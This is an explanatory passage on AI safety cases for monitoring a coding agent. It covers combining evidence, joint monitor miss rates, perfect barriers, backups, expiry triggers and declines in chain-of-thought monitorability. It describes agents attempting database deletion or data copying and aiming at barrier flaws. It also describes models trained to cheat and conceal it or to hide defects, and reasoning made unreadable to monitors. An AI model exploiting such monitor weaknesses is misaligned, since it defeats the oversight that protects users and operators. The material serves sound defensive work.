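Yang recommends choosing layers that work in different ways and then measuring the whole stack. The company can start by running the second monitor on the ten test attempts that the first one missed. If the second monitor catches nine, the joint miss rate in the tests is 1 in 100, as expected if the two monitors' misses are independent. But at 95% confidence, the true joint miss rate could still be as high as 4.7%, so the company can't rule out a φ of 0.4. To be 95% confident that the two monitors together miss at most 1% of attempts, it needs 299 tests without a joint miss, the same number it would need to show that one monitor catches at least 99%.

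The company can't run fewer tests by measuring each monitor separately and multiplying the results, because separate tests can't show whether the monitors miss the same attempts. It can still add layers that seem likely to fail in different ways, such as the rule against database deletions. But until it has tested the monitors together, it should claim no more for the two in its safety case than it could claim for the better one alone.

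## How can weak lines of evidence be combined into one safety claim?

Besides two monitors run on the same attempts, a safety case may contain claims that all have to be true, separate lines of evidence for one claim, barriers that may never fail, and backups that matter only after something else has failed. Each requires a different calculation, and which calculation is used can matter more than the test results. Bloomfield and Rushby take three sub-claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%. Confidence in the conclusion is 61% if it needs all three and they are independent, but 99.7% if each is independent evidence for the whole conclusion.

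Guiochet and colleagues call the parts of an argument complementary if each covers a portion of the claim, and alternative if each supports the whole claim alone. In their model, if both parts have full weight and confidence is 50% in one and 75% in the other, confidence in the claim is 37.5% for a complementary argument and 87.5% for an alternative one. A reviewer can tell which kind an argument is by supposing that one part is false and asking whether the rest would still support the conclusion.

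### Claims that all have to be true

The coding company wants to claim that its monitor prevents most harmful attempts. That requires three things: the monitor runs on every task, it catches as many attempts as it did in tests, and someone acts on its alarms in time. If the company has 90% confidence in each of these and they are independent, the product rule gives 73% confidence that all three are true. A fourth independent requirement at 90% lowers the figure to 66%. When a conclusion needs every claim on a list to be true, each uncertain claim added to the list makes the conclusion less certain, even if the claim is well supported.

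Combined confidence is higher if one claim being true makes the next more likely. For example, a company that has managed to put its monitor on every server is probably also competent at answering alarms. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate confidence in each claim assuming the previous ones are true, then multiply the estimates. In their example, this raises confidence in the second claim from 85% to 89% and in the third from 80% to 95%, which raises the combined confidence from 61% to 76%.

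The company can also gain confidence by making a weaker claim about its monitor. The monitor caught 90 of 100 test attempts, which supports a catch rate of at least 80% with more than 99% confidence, provided the tests resemble real use. Using that claim raises the total confidence from 73% to about 80%. The company then has to calculate its risk with a miss rate of 20% instead of 10%, but a weak monitor is more useful in this kind of argument when the claim about it is modest and nearly certain.

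### Layers against the same hazard

When two monitors check the same attempt, one catch is enough, so the company needs their joint miss rate. With the overlap assumed in the running example, that rate is 4.6%, so at least one monitor flags 95.4% of attempts. Multiplying the two miss rates would give 1%, which is too optimistic. Multiplying the two catch rates would give 81%, which is too pessimistic because it counts an attempt as caught only if both monitors flag it.

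A monitor with a poor catch rate can still be useful if it catches attempts that other monitors miss. A third monitor that caught only 5% of all attempts would cut the joint miss rate from 4.6% to 2.3% if it caught half of the attempts that the other two miss. The company would need to test all three monitors on the same attempts to show this.

The 4.6% figure is about attempts, and whether the company should believe it is a separate question. Adding layers doesn't make the figure more credible if all the evidence about them comes from one doubtful test. In that case, the company needs another line of evidence. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several diverse sub-arguments for the same claim might make high confidence easier to reach.

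### Separate legs under one claim

Safety engineers combine separate lines of evidence for one claim in a multi-legged argument. The one in the safety case for the Sizewell B reactor had two legs. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes a leg as evidence and assumptions that together support a claim at some level of confidence. A leg may be weak because its evidence is too thin or because an assumption is false, and more evidence of the same kind helps only with the first problem.

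Suppose the company claims that its agent attempts harm in at most 1 task in 10,000. One leg is the monitor's record from earlier use, which assumes that the monitor catches about as much in use as it did in tests. Let a be the doubt that remains even if the assumption is true, because the record is short, and let p be the probability that the assumption is false. If the company pessimistically treats the claim as false whenever the assumption is, then

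doubt from one leg ≤ a(1 − p) + p

With *a* and *p* both at 10%, the doubt is 19% and the confidence 81%. A much longer record could reduce *a* to nearly zero, but confidence would still not rise above 90% because *p* would remain at 10%.

The company now adds a second leg, a large set of simulated tasks in which the agent attempted no harm. This leg assumes that the agent behaves in simulations as it does in real work. Let r be the probability that both assumptions are false. If at least one is true, the company has one sound leg and the doubt is a, so

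doubt from two legs ≤ a(1 − r) + r

The benefit depends on how often the assumptions fail together:

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 0% (they never fail together) | 90% |

The figures go no higher than 90% because Bloomfield and Littlewood give no extra credit when both legs are sound. If two sound legs made the claim certain, confidence would be 97.2% with independent assumptions, but they call this perhaps unrealistically optimistic. Also assuming independence, they reach 98.1% by combining a statistical leg with a mathematical proof, which leaves no doubt if its assumptions are true.

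In the company's case, r may be larger than it looks. If the company uses the same monitor to decide whether the agent attempted harm in the simulated tasks, a blind spot in the monitor undermines both legs. The legs would be more separate if the company checked the outcome directly, for example by comparing every file and database before and after each task.

Even without such an obvious link, Bloomfield and Littlewood expect the assumptions to be related. Finding that one is false suggests that people don't understand the system well, which is a reason to doubt the other. They cite research showing that physicists measuring constants such as the speed of light were overconfident about their accuracy for more than a century, despite having many laboratories around the world.

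Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for combining diverse lines of evidence multiplies the doubts. If tests give 95% confidence and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%, the combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. They then multiply the resulting 99.5% by the confidence that the lines of evidence are diverse and sufficient. If that is 90%, the total is about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from the tests alone. The total drops because the formula gives no credit if the lines of evidence turn out not to be diverse. A company that would still trust its tests in that case could keep the 95%.

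Overlap matters even more when the legs are weak. Two legs at 49% each give 74% if they are independent, but the true figure could be as low as 49% if they address the same concerns, or as high as 98% if they address entirely different ones.

### How good news can lower confidence

In Bloomfield and Littlewood's formula, adding a second favorable leg either raises confidence in the safety claim or leaves it unchanged. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found that it can also lower confidence. They built a Bayesian network for a system that must fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. One leg consists of tests, which an oracle scores as passed or failed. The other is a formal verification that the software matches its specification. Either the oracle or the specification may be wrong, and if one is, the other probably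 is too.

A second leg often helps. With one set of beliefs, each leg alone left 12% doubt and the two together left 4.5%. Multiplying the doubts as if the legs were independent would have given 1.4%, which is too low by a factor of about three.

With another set of beliefs, the results were:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
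| Both | 96.7% |

Each leg is good news by itself, but adding the verification to the tests makes the doubt almost 90 times as large.

In this example, a successful verification weakens the evidence from testing because it suggests that the specification may be wrong. Software written to a correct specification has less than a 1% chance of passing the verification, because perfect software is rare. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that anything passes if the specification is wrong. Success is therefore more than a hundred times as likely with a wrong specification as with a correct one, and it raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. When the specification is wrong, the oracle that judges the test results nearly always is too, and a broken oracle would have passed all 10,006 tests whatever the software did. Similarly, a perfect score on an exam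 that almost nobody passes can be a sign that the teacher used the wrong answer key, which casts doubt on every other exam graded with that key.

Passing tests can also lower confidence when an argument rests on a single line of evidence. In another example, confidence fell from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure. The beliefs assumed in that example implied about seven failures in that many tests, so seeing none suggested that the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, was missing failures.

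The company would face this problem if its monitor raised no alarms for three months. A working monitor with a 2% false-alarm rate would raise about 2,000 false alarms in 100,000 tasks, so having none would be strong evidence that the monitor was off or not receiving its input. If reviewers had been auditing the agent from the same logs, their clean audit would also lose much of its value.

Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the beliefs in their main example may be unrealistic, especially the initial near certainty that the specification is correct. They take no position on whether real experts would hold beliefs that produce the effect. They also found no case in which adding clean tests to a successful verification lowered confidence, although in one case the tests added almost none. The result therefore shows that the effect is possible but gives little indication of how often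 it occurs. Before adding a leg, the company should ask how likely the same favorable evidence would be if an assumption shared with the other leg were false.

### A monitor and a possibly perfect barrier

Some safeguards are simple enough that they may never fail. The shutdown software at Sizewell B had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. Such a claim might have been possible for the simpler hardware backup. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to combine the failure rate of a complex system with the probability that a simple one is perfect.

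In the coding company example, the two monitors correspond to the complex system. The possibly perfect barrier is an access limit that makes the database server refuse any deletion from the agent. Let pA be the probability that both monitors miss an attempt to delete the database, and let pB be the probability that the barrier is imperfect, meaning that it would fail to stop at least one such attempt.

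The two safeguards can be in four combinations on any attempt. If the monitors catch it, the database survives whether or not the barrier is perfect. If the monitors miss it but the barrier is perfect, the database survives too. A loss is possible only if the monitors miss the attempt and the barrier is imperfect. An imperfect barrier may still stop most attempts, but Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever the other safeguard does. Then

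P(loss) ≤ P(monitors miss and barrier imperfect)
= P(monitors miss, given that the barrier is imperfect) × P(barrier imperfect)
= pA × pB

With a joint miss rate of 4.6% and a 20% chance that the barrier is imperfect, the bound is 0.046 × 0.2, or 0.92% per attempt. The company has to show that the 4.6% holds for attempts to delete a database, since its original monitor was bad at catching those.

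Adding the barrier helps more than adding the second monitor. The original monitor alone misses 10% of attempts. Adding the second monitor reduces this to 4.6%, but adding the barrier instead reduces it to 2%, even though there is a one in five chance that the barrier is useless.

The barrier's advantage grows with repeated attempts. If the agent tries ten times and the monitors' joint misses are independent from one attempt to the next, the chance that at least one attempt gets past both monitors is 38%. With the barrier, the chance of a loss is at most 20% of that, or 7.5%. After a thousand attempts, at least one will almost certainly have got past both monitors, but the chance of a loss still can't exceed 20%, because a perfect barrier never fails, no matter how often the agent tries.

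### Why independence is easier to defend here

The last step of the derivation assumes that the monitors are no more or less likely to miss a particular attempt if the barrier has a flaw. A similar assumption fails for two monitors because they tend to miss the same hard attempts, so the company has to know how strongly their misses overlap. But whether the barrier has a flaw doesn't depend on how hard an attempt is, so pA and pB are enough for a monitor and a possibly perfect barrier.

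People's beliefs about the two numbers can still be linked. If the monitors do much worse than expected, the company may suspect that its engineers have misunderstood the danger, and then it should trust the barrier less as well. Littlewood and Rushby collect such worries, along with any faults that the two safeguards share, in a separate probability C that the whole argument is wrong. If it is wrong, they assume that a failure is certain:

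P(loss) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

For a well-engineered system of this kind, they suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB. The bound is then 2 in 100,000, half of which comes from C. British assessors commonly reject any claimed failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, because some doubt of this kind always remains.

The coding company can't plausibly claim so little doubt. If it puts C at 5%, the bound becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0092, or about 5.9%. Five percentage points of that now come from doubt about the argument as a whole, so halving the monitors' joint miss rate would lower the bound only to about 5.4%. The monitors still contribute a great deal, because the bound would be 24% without them. With only the original monitor it would be 6.9%, so adding the second lowers it by one percentage point.

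Another method avoids C and doesn't require the beliefs to be independent. Littlewood and Rushby describe it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the company is 95% confident that pA is at most 4.6%, and 90% confident that pB is at most 20%, it can be at least 85% confident that the chance of a loss per attempt is at most 0.92%.

The derivation is weaker when the threat is a capable agent. In a reactor, a flaw in the backup system doesn't change which emergencies occur. But an agent that learns of a flaw in the barrier may direct its attempts there, and the monitors may be worse at catching those than the attempts in the company's tests. The company would then need the monitors' miss rate for attempts by an agent that knows of the flaw. If that rate were 50%, the bound would be 10% instead of 0.92%. The original bound still holds for honest mistakes, because they don't depend on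 whether the barrier has a flaw.

### What an access limit or a network block has to be

A barrier is perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense if it never allows the harm in question, however long it is in use. A barrier can match its specification and still be imperfect, because the specification may be wrong. For example, whoever specified a network block may have forgotten one of the routes out. The company therefore has to start from the harm, such as "The agent deletes production data", and cover every account, tool and connection through which the agent could cause it.

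The barrier must also apply one fixed rule to everything. One candidate is an account permission that prevents the agent from deleting anything. A filter that judges whether each command looks dangerous doesn't qualify, because its success varies with the command. The text patterns in Yang's study were simple and useful, but they missed some harmful actions, so pB for that rule layer is 100% and the bound reduces to the miss rate of the monitors used alongside it. The July 2026 breakout at OpenAI suggests that a sandbox with many features may not qualify either.

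The barrier has to be small enough for people to examine completely, preferably with a formal proof. Developers may find and repair faults before it reaches its final form, but after that a single test failure invalidates the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would replace the whole channel. An access limit that administrators change every week is in effect a new barrier every week. The barrier also has to work without the monitors and be out of the agent's reach, since otherwise one fault could disable both the barrier and the monitors.

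Finally, the agent must never need the action that the access limit blocks. If engineers regularly want the agent to delete old records, for example, someone will add exceptions to the limit, and each exception makes a flaw more likely.

A figure like 20% is hard to estimate because the company has only one such barrier and can't measure how often such barriers are perfect. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the barriers that the same process might have produced and asking what share would have a flaw. If thorough audits had found flaws in one in five of the company's earlier access limits, 20% would be a reasonable start. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for formally verified software, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities.

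The company may also not need a perfect channel. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which can fail, but so rarely that it hardly matters in practice. Allowing for these failures raises the bound by at most their tiny probability.

### Limiting the damage, or triggering stronger measures

A backup doesn't stop any attempts. It reduces the last term of the expected-harm formula:

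expected harm = number of attempts × share that get through × harm left after recovery

Suppose all ten attempts that the company expects in three months are aimed at data that the barrier protects, and backups cover all but 1 in 100 targets. The chance of an irreversible loss is then about 10 × 0.0092 × 0.01, or 0.092%, just under the 0.1% limit in the company's top claim.

The 5% doubt has to be added back into the estimate, and its effect depends on what it covers. If the company doubts everything, including the backups, the chance of a loss could be about 5%. If it doubts only the monitors and the barrier, then in the worst case all ten attempts succeed, and there is a 10% chance that at least one hits something without a backup. The total chance of a loss is then about 0.6%. The top claim fails in both cases, but having a separate backup makes a loss about nine times less likely.

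The backup should get this credit only if it works when the other safeguards have failed. If one administrator account controls both the database and its backups, misuse of that account could destroy both. Backups also don't help with irreversible harms, such as a leak of customer records.

For a leak, an alarm that triggers stronger measures may be more useful. Suppose an agent copies out a fifth of the customer records on each of five days, and a weak monitor has a 30% chance of noticing each day's copying. If the chances are independent and the company cuts the agent's access on the evening of an alarm, the leak lasts 2.8 days on average. The monitor misses 70% of the daily copying but still prevents almost half of the harm. If it instead has a blind spot, so that it has a 30% chance of noticing on the first day and never notices after that, the average is 3.8 days. The same alarm would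 not reduce the harm from a one-second deletion, which would finish before the company cut access.

An alarm helps only if every later step works too. In the shutdown example from Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in three steps: 48% for detecting a new kind of attack, 81% for updating the safety case after detection, and 56% for then removing the model. The product is 22% confidence in the whole response.

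Stronger measures also have drawbacks. Littlewood and Rushby add the risk from unnecessary alarms to the risk from missed failures, and weigh each by its consequences. The coding company gets about 2,000 false alarms in three months. If each one shut the agent down for every engineer for an hour, the agent would hardly ever run. The company could instead respond to every alarm by withdrawing write access from a single task until its user confirms the work, which would be much less disruptive.

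A false alarm can also be dangerous. In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 was in a series of stalls when a monitor detected the plane rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. The readings were correct, but the monitor's designers had considered such readings implausible, so they had built it to treat them as a sign of faulty electronics and trigger a reset. The reset blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover control. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor had worked as designed, but its designers had chosen a poor sign of the fault they were worried about. Stopping a coding agent halfway through moving a database could likewise cause the loss the company wants to prevent.

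The opposite mistake is to make an alarm too easy to ignore. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them was still classed as working, even though it could no longer send commands to the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. The coding company's alarms likewise shouldn't depend on the agent, or on anything the agent controls, to confirm that something is wrong.

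### The five ways side by side

| Structure | Formula | Main assumption | Typical error | When a weak monitor earns real credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims have to be true | Confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ | Each figure is the confidence in a claim given that the previous ones are true | Taking a longer list for a stronger case | The claim about it is modest and almost certain |
| Layers act against the same hazard | Joint miss rate, including overlap | Joint tests resemble real attempts | Multiplying miss rates as if they were independent | It catches attempts that the other layers miss |
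| Separate legs support one claim | Doubt ≤ a(1 − r) + r | The legs seldom rest on false assumptions at the same time | Overlooking a shared assumption | Its record would look different if the claim were false, and the other legs don't depend on it |
| A monitor is paired with a possibly perfect barrier | Chance of loss ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB | A flaw in the barrier doesn't change which attempts occur | Treating a merely reliable filter as possibly perfect | Its miss rate holds for the attempts that the barrier should stop |
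| One layer limits the damage, or an alarm triggers stronger measures | Share that gets through × harm left after recovery | Recovery still works when the first layer has failed | Counting on recovery from harm that nobody can undo | Harm builds up slowly, and someone acts on the alarm |

A real safety case nests several of these structures. The company's two monitors are layers. Their joint miss rate becomes pA in the barrier formula, and the result of that formula becomes the share that gets through in the backup formula. The claim that the joint miss rate is 4.6% may have two legs, such as tests by two separate teams. Any mistake in one result carries into the next calculation, and the same piece of evidence can enter at more than one point.

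### Counting the same evidence twice

Using a monitor as both a layer and a leg is legitimate, but the two uses share one uncertain number, the catch rate. If the monitor's catch rate is c and the company has confirmed k attempts among its alarms, the estimated number that it missed is

missed attempts = k × (1 − c) / c

For the company's nine confirmed attempts, halving the catch rate from 90% to 45% raises the estimated number of missed attempts from one to eleven, because the estimated total and the share missed both rise.

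The company should carry each possible catch rate through the whole calculation, because averaging the number of attempts and the miss rate separately underestimates the missed attempts. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the true catch rate is 45% and a 90% chance that it is 90%. The average number of attempts is then 11 and the average miss rate is 14.5%, which multiply to 1.6 missed attempts. But the number of attempts is highest in the case where the monitor is worst, so calculating the missed attempts in each case before averaging gives a higher figure, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.0. The company could also estimate the number of attempts from a source that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as damage that engineers found themselves.

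The same evidence can also be counted twice if it appears in more than one leg of the argument. Herd and colleagues call two opinions about a claim independent only if the information behind them doesn't overlap. They add up evidence from independent sources, but average it if the sources depend on each other. Suppose the company enters a test record of 90 catches and 10 misses twice, once from the monitoring team's report and once from a reviewer who read that report. Adding the two entries would halve the calculated uncertainty from 0.02 to 0.01 with no new tests, while averaging them would leave it at 0.02. Having two teams interpret the same logs separately provides some protection against mistakes in interpretation, but none against incomplete logs.

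To find which figures in the safety case depend on the monitor, the company can imagine learning that the monitor had been switched off for half of the three months. Any figures that would have to change depend on the monitor, and the company shouldn't treat any two of them as independent.

Doubts can also be counted twice, which makes a system look worse than the evidence suggests. This happens if the company lowers its monitors' catch rates because the tests may be unrealistic, and then includes the same worry in the 5% doubt about the whole argument. Herd and colleagues prevent this by marking an assumption as used once they have included it in the calculation, so that nobody applies it again higher up in the argument. The company could do the same with a short list that assigns each doubt to one place in the argument.

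## What should happen to the argument as a monitor degrades?

The coding company measured its monitor's 90% catch rate on one version of its agent. When a new version arrives, the company won't know the catch rate until it tests again, even if the monitor hasn't changed. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its reasoning than the model before it, and Pachocki and colleagues expect the trend to continue. A safety case that relies on a monitor therefore needs a plan for what to do if the monitor gets worse.

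### What carries over to a new model

A safety case covers a particular system, and a new version of the agent is a different system. To reuse the old catch rate, the company would also have to argue that the new version is at least as easy to monitor as the old one for the hazard in question. The update being small isn't enough to support that claim. In Nishimura-Gasparian's work, training on just 240 examples tripled how often four open models followed instructions about their reasoning.

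Some evidence carries over to the new version. The rehearsal in which engineers rebuilt the database still counts, provided the new version can't reach the backup either. Drills that measure how fast people respond to an alarm still count too. A proof that an access limit works remains valid, although a more capable agent might find a route that the limit never covered. The company has to remeasure anything that depends on what the agent attempts or what the monitor catches.

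Repeating the old tests may not be enough. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* notes that capability tests suffice for models that lack the abilities needed for certain severe harms, but that the evidence required changes as models improve. If the new agent can do something dangerous that the old one couldn't, the company needs a different argument.

### Expiry conditions

The company can use the scope of its safety case to state when the case stops applying. Its case might expire as soon as one of these things happens:

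- The agent's developer releases a new version or retrains the current one.
- Someone changes the monitor, its instructions or its cutoff.
- The agent gets a new tool, account or permission.
- A measurement crosses a limit stated in the case.
- The three months end.

Even an improvement to the monitor belongs on the list, because the tests were run on the old monitor. The company also has to be able to notice each event. For example, if it rents the agent from an outside provider, it needs the provider to announce updates.

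When the safety case expires, there should be an automatic consequence, such as the agent losing write access until someone signs a new case. If the agent keeps running during the review, the people who want it to run have little reason to finish it.

A *dynamic safety case* is a safety case that its owners regularly update with data from the running system. They link its claims to measurements, so that a bad result marks the linked claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported. Someone then has to repair the argument or restrict the system.

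### When the catch rate falls to 50%

Suppose the monitor catches only 50% of the new version's harmful attempts, while its false-alarm rate stays at 2%. Silence now multiplies the odds of a harmful attempt by 0.50/0.98, or about a half, instead of a tenth. For a task with a 10% prior chance of containing an attempt, silence leaves a 5.4% chance instead of 1.1%. The company may not notice the change from its alarms, because it would expect five confirmed attempts in three months instead of nine, which looks like an improvement in the agent's behavior.

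How much a second monitor helps depends on what the safety case claimed for the pair. If the second monitor still catches 90%, the joint miss rate goes from 1–10% to 5–10%. The lower figure in each range assumes the monitors' misses are independent, and the upper figure assumes they fully overlap.

Two safety cases could both start with a 0.1% risk of an irreversible loss before a monitor declines. The first treats the monitors as independent and has backups for all but 1 in 100 targets. The second credits only a single 90% monitor and has backups for all but 1 in 1,000. After the decline, the risk in the first case rises to 0.5%, because the weaker monitor now catches only half of what the other monitor misses, down from 90%. The risk in the second case stays at 0.1%, because that case relies on better backups instead of a second monitor.

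The second case is safe only while one monitor still catches 90%. If both monitors read the agent's reasoning and the agent starts writing less of it, both will probably get worse. If each catches only 50%, the joint miss rate is between 25% and 50%, and the risk in the second case could also reach 0.5%.

The company can't reuse its old value for φ, the correlation between the monitors' misses, either. With miss rates of 50% and 10%, φ can't exceed one third. The old value of 0.4 would give a joint miss rate of 11%, which is impossible because the better monitor alone misses only 10%.

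### The lowest acceptable catch rate

The company can work backward from the risk it is willing to tolerate to the catch rate it needs:

minimum catch rate = 1 − tolerable risk / (number of attempts × chance that a missed attempt causes the loss)

For a tolerable risk of 0.1% over three months, this gives:

| Targets without a backup | Minimum catch rate with 10 attempts | Minimum catch rate with 20 attempts |
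|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 95% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 80% | 90% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 50% |

So no single catch rate is good enough for every safety case. If all but 1 in 10,000 targets had backups and there were ten attempts, the company wouldn't need a monitor for this claim at all. But a new version that makes twice as many attempts raises the minimum catch rate, even if the monitor is as good as before.

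Doubt about the monitor also raises the minimum catch rate. Suppose backups cover all but 1 in 1,000 targets, and the company sees a 5% chance that its tests are misleading and the monitor catches nothing. That possibility contributes 0.05% to the risk, half of what the company can tolerate, so the minimum catch rate rises from 90% to about 95%. If backups cover all but 1 in 100 targets, the same doubt contributes 0.5%, and no catch rate is high enough.

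### What it costs to notice a decline

To detect a fall in the catch rate from p₁ to p₂, the company can test both versions of the agent and compare the results. The usual approximation for the number of test cases per version is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power).

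| Fall in the catch rate | Test cases per version |
|---|---|
| From 90% to 50% | About 20 |
| From 90% to 80% | About 200 |
| From 90% to 85% | About 680 |
| From 99% to 98% | About 2,300 |

A gradual decline in a monitor takes many more test cases to detect than a collapse. A fall in the monitor's detection rate from 90% to 80% doubles the expected harm, as does a fall from 99% to 98%, but the second takes more than ten times as many cases to detect. Checking ten hazards separately for a fall from 90% to 80% would take about 2,000 cases for every new version, and each such fall would still have a one in five chance of going unnoticed.

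A company can also pass this kind of comparison by testing too little. With only 20 cases per version, it would miss a fall from 90% to 80% more than four times in five, and it might conclude that nothing had changed. It is safer to allow a release only when tests show that the monitor still meets the minimum, because then a company that runs too few tests can't release the new version. If the minimum is 80%, the company could require the monitor to catch at least 87 of 100 new test attempts. A monitor that catches 80% would pass less than 5% of the time, and one that still catches 90% would pass about 88% of the time.

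### Indicators that trigger action

Tests before a release don't cover what changes afterward, so engineers also use safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in a safety case. A useful indicator specifies a quantity, a threshold, who acts when the quantity crosses it, and how quickly. 日本時事新聞 reports a simple example from OpenAI, which trains its models without internet access and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects even one connection from the model to the internet.

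Most indicators for a monitor need more judgment. The coding company might use these, assuming it needs a catch rate of at least 80%:

| Quantity | Threshold | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks missing from the monitor's logs | One | The system withdraws the agent's write access | Immediately |
| False alarms, normally about 150 a week | Below 75 or above 300 | The monitoring team checks the monitor and its input | One working day |
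| Share of tasks with little or no written reasoning | Above 30% | The monitoring team retests the monitor | One week |
| Harmful actions that engineers find and the monitor missed | Two in a month | The head of security restricts the agent | Same day |

The third indicator can give a warning before anyone has found a missed attempt. A monitor that catches 99% of attempts with informative reasoning and 54% of those without it will catch about 86% overall when 30% of attempts lack such reasoning. Ordinary tasks are only a rough guide to harmful attempts, so crossing the threshold leads to a new test rather than an immediate shutdown.

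The fourth indicator is more direct but less sensitive. If engineers find every miss, a 90% monitor will reach two misses in a month only about 4% of the time, and a 50% monitor about half the time. But engineers will overlook some misses, so the indicator will often fail to trigger when it should.

The company can derive its time limits from the tolerable risk. With backups for all but 1 in 2,000 targets and a monitor that actually catches 90%, the risk over three months is 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit. If the catch rate drops to 50%, risk builds up five times as fast, and the company has about 22 days before the total exceeds the limit, so a monthly review could come too late.

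### Restricting, replacing or stopping

After such a drop, returning to the previous version of the agent is often the quickest remedy, because the evidence about that version still holds. This doesn't work if the provider has retired that version or if the problem comes from a change in how engineers use the agent.

Restricting the agent's access is almost as quick. With a catch rate of 50% and backups for all but 1 in 2,000 targets, the company can tolerate four attempts in three months instead of ten. It could, for example, let the agent propose changes to the database and have an engineer run them. This makes the agent less useful, but the protection doesn't depend on anyone being able to read its reasoning.

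Adding a different kind of layer keeps more of the agent's usefulness. An access limit with a 20% chance of being imperfect would cut the risk from 0.25% to 0.05%, if the limit covers everything the agent might attack. Another monitor that reads the same reasoning would be a poor choice.

New kinds of monitor may not be ready in time. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues identify more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, including AI systems that store memories in forms people can't read. They think methods that examine a model's internal signals are a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. For now, fixed access limits and backups are more dependable replacements, at least for harms they can contain.

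If none of this brings the risk below the limit, the company has to stop using the agent for those tasks. If a model might cause a catastrophe and tests show that it can encode its reasoning, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* leaves the developer two options: give up this kind of safety case, or retrain the model with less of the pressure that led to the encoding. A developer that gives up the safety case and has no other argument should not deploy the model.

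### Keeping reasoning readable

Retraining is the developer's job, and Schulz's roadmap collects several techniques for it. A second model can paraphrase the chain of thought before the first model continues. If the first model still performs as well, it was probably using the ordinary meaning of the text. Developers can also have different models write different parts of the reasoning, and freeze some of those models so that they can't learn a private language. Few of these techniques have been tested much, and many would make training more expensive or the model less capable.

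Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, published in October, tried to improve the reasoning more directly. Their method rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the answer that follows. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought and answers, and each answer earns

reward = [ln P(answer | its own reasoning) − ln (average of P(answer | reasoning) over all the chains)] / length of the answer

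Suppose there are four chains, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the answer were equally likely after each chain, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would add no information about the answer beyond what was in the prompt.

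The most informative quarter of the chains of thought all receive the same reward, so training concentrates on the rest. Another term penalizes the model for changing which answers follow from a given chain, because it might otherwise get the reward by using a code that is informative only to itself.

Anwar and colleagues first tested the method on a model they trained to shorten its reasoning. On difficult science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability.

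They also used a small model that they had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks and conceal it. The monitor's catch rate rose from 1.4% to 37%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model also cheated on 27% of tasks instead of 86%. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of tasks to 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. A 37% catch rate would still be far below the coding company's minimum. Without the penalty term, the catch rate reached 55%, but false alarms rose to 20%.

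The results were better for a customer-service model that had learned to conceal product defects. The share of relevant replies in which it denied defects fell from 56% to 25%, and the share of those denials that the monitor caught rose from 40% to 93%. On three safety benchmarks, with models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor, the accuracy of monitors that read the reasoning rose by 3 to 11 percentage points, but never above 75%.

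These results all come from controlled experiments. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the method works on natural failures in stronger agents, and whether the gains persist after later training.

### Whether trained reasoning is still evidence

A harmless-looking chain of thought is good evidence partly because nobody rewarded the model for making it look harmless. Training on the chain of thought can remove that reason to trust it. Schulz warns that rewarding readable reasoning removes obvious gibberish but may encourage a model to hide meaning in ordinary-looking text.

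Even when developers don't train a model's reasoning directly, training its answers to look safe can carry over into the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies a second way this can happen. Each word depends on the words before it, so safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely, and training then reinforces both. The paper's two countermeasures achieved a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

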